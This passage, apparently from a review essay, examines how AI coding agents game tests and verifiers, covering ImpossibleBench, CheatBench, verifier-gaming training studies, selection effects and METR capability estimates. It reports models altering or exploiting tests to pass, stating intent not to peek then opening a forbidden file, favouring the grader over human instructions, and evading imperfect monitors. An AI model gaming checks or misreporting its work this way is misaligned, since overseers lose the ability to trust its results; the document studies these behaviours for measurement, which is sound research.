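ImpossibleBench was an early attempt to measure this. Zhong and colleagues took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and had a model alter the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. One version changed a single expected answer, and another added a check that conflicted with an existing one. For the tasks based on SWE-bench Verified, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. The instructions told the model to stop and explain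 if it found a faulty test. A model that follows the instructions should therefore score zero, so every pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting checks. On a set of shorter programming problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. When models could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across all models on the conflicting version rose from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated submissions. The agents could read and edit the tests while they worked, which gave them some feedback before their first submission. But filtering among separate runs can't explain the 33% rate, because nobody discarded any runs.

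Gaming was more common on tasks that were easier in their original form. Someone who read only the accepted samples in the illustration would see the opposite.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also used impossible coding tasks and excluded none of its 600 planned runs. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 runs, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked what it would do in written dilemmas. The study examined whether three of the models explained the conflict to the user, and they did so clearly in only 27% of their cheating runs.

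Impossible tasks are an imperfect measure of cheating. Phan and colleagues argue that a model may think the task is broken and try to fix it, and may tell the user so. Their benchmark, CheatBench, instead uses tasks that seem possible and gives the model access to help it shouldn't use. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but it could also find the answer in its environment. An agent cheats if it tries to get the answer this way, even if it fails, but not if it only notices that it could.

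Nine current agents' average scores across ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These averages combine different measures, so they aren't purely rates per attempt. The software category measures a kind of coverage, because it counts a task as cheating if any recorded attempt cheated, and another category measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's views. A low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

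### Learned behaviour or a goal?

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that training causes gaming. The researchers showed models trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule that explained the labels. Some answers fitted every example without stating any general rule. The researchers detected these answers by renaming the trains and checking each answer again. A general rule, such as "a train with a red car goes east", still works after the names change.

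Each model gave one answer per task. GPT-5 and other models trained with verifiable rewards gave some answers that gamed the verifier, while models without that training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gave none. Of these answers, 458 were in the upper ten levels of difficulty and 40 were in the lower ten. Nobody had filtered the answers, so the increase on harder tasks came from the models themselves. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

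These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the original check increasingly gave answers that failed once the names changed, while the copy trained with the stricter check did not. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the difference, although it covers only one kind of puzzle.

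Training on accepted samples can build a verifier's mistakes into a model, so the model in the illustration could learn to game the hard task in half of its single attempts. Moya and colleagues show that training can also increase the share of accepted answers that are gamed, so that the acceptance rate rises while the model produces fewer correct answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, correct accepted answers fall from 45% of all outputs to 42%. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, the result depends more on whether the model can exploit a verifier's errors than on how often those errors occur.

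A model that often games tests in single attempts has a tendency to do so, but gaming them may not be its goal. On one version of ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the instructions told it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under stricter instructions. Some of the cheating may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a contradictory request. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the larger software tasks under the strict instructions, but giving it a way to stop and ask for human help reduced that to 9%.

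A model's stated intentions aren't a reliable guide to its behavior either. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work but opened the file in its next step.

A better sign of a goal would be behaviour that changes with the model's beliefs about the scorer, consistent with the tests of agency discussed earlier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes such an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on claims about what its users, developers and grading algorithm preferred, to see which it would follow when human instructions and the grader conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. Outside such experiments, METR found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind an attack on the company Hugging Face had put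 sustained effort into getting their scorer to accept their work, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

### Comparing raw samples with submitted ones

The two readings predict different results if someone compares all of a model's samples with the ones that the scaffold submits:

1. The researcher draws a fixed number of independent samples for each task, using the scaffold's own prompt.
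2. People, or a check separate from the verifier, label every sample as honest or gaming, including samples that the verifier rejects.
3. The scaffold runs its usual verifier and selector on the same samples.
4. The researcher compares the rate of gaming before and after selection, task by task.

If gaming rises from 0.1% of raw samples to 50% of submitted ones, filtering accounts for nearly all of the submitted rate, whereas a rise from 40% to 45% means the model was already gaming the verifier often. If the selector only removed failures, gaming would make up g/(g + h) of the submissions, so a higher share means the selector is favouring it. Comparing raw and submitted samples shows whether the high rate comes from the model or the filter, but it takes a training experiment like the one by Helff and colleagues to show how the model came to game the verifier.

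Labeling the samples takes the most work. A researcher has to label about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of something that happens 0.1% of the time. The verifier can't supply the labels, because it gives gaming and honest solutions the same verdict. Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of information from the verifier alone can reveal which accepted answers are wrong. A separate judge also makes mistakes. If 0.1% of samples are gaming and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real case. It can also miss real cases, as the models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors did when they caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger software tasks.

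No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make the full comparison. ImpossibleBench measures how often models game the tests, but its accepted samples can't show amplification, because the benchmark is designed so that every accepted sample is gaming. Other work covers only accepted runs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found gaming in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Neither figure shows how common the behaviour was among all runs.

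The closest comparison comes from Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight possible next actions, and a second model chose one before anything ran. Two different models took turns as the proposer, and each attempted 89 command-line tasks four times. A judging agent then looked for gaming in the runs that passed:

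| | Passing runs | Passing runs that gamed the task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| With selection | 1,870 | 13 | 0.7% |

Selection didn't noticeably increase gaming, although there are too few cases to rule out a doubling. The experiment also doesn't test whether a filter amplifies gaming, because the selector judged which action seemed to make progress and never saw the final test results. On one task, it still kept choosing the steps that led to a shortcut.

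The researchers didn't examine failed runs, so the rate of attempted gaming is unknown. Successful gaming made up about 0.6% of all 712 unfiltered runs and 0.9% of the runs that passed. A much larger increase wasn't possible because about 60% of the runs passed. A better test would use tasks that the model almost always fails.

### Three estimates from the same runs

The way evaluators treat gaming can change a measurement of the model's ability far more than it changes an ordinary pass rate. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, again estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

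| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but the lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, at least 24 times as long.

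Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the task as intended, but the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model could satisfy the verifier. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

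METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and it thinks results as high as 270 hours are far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.
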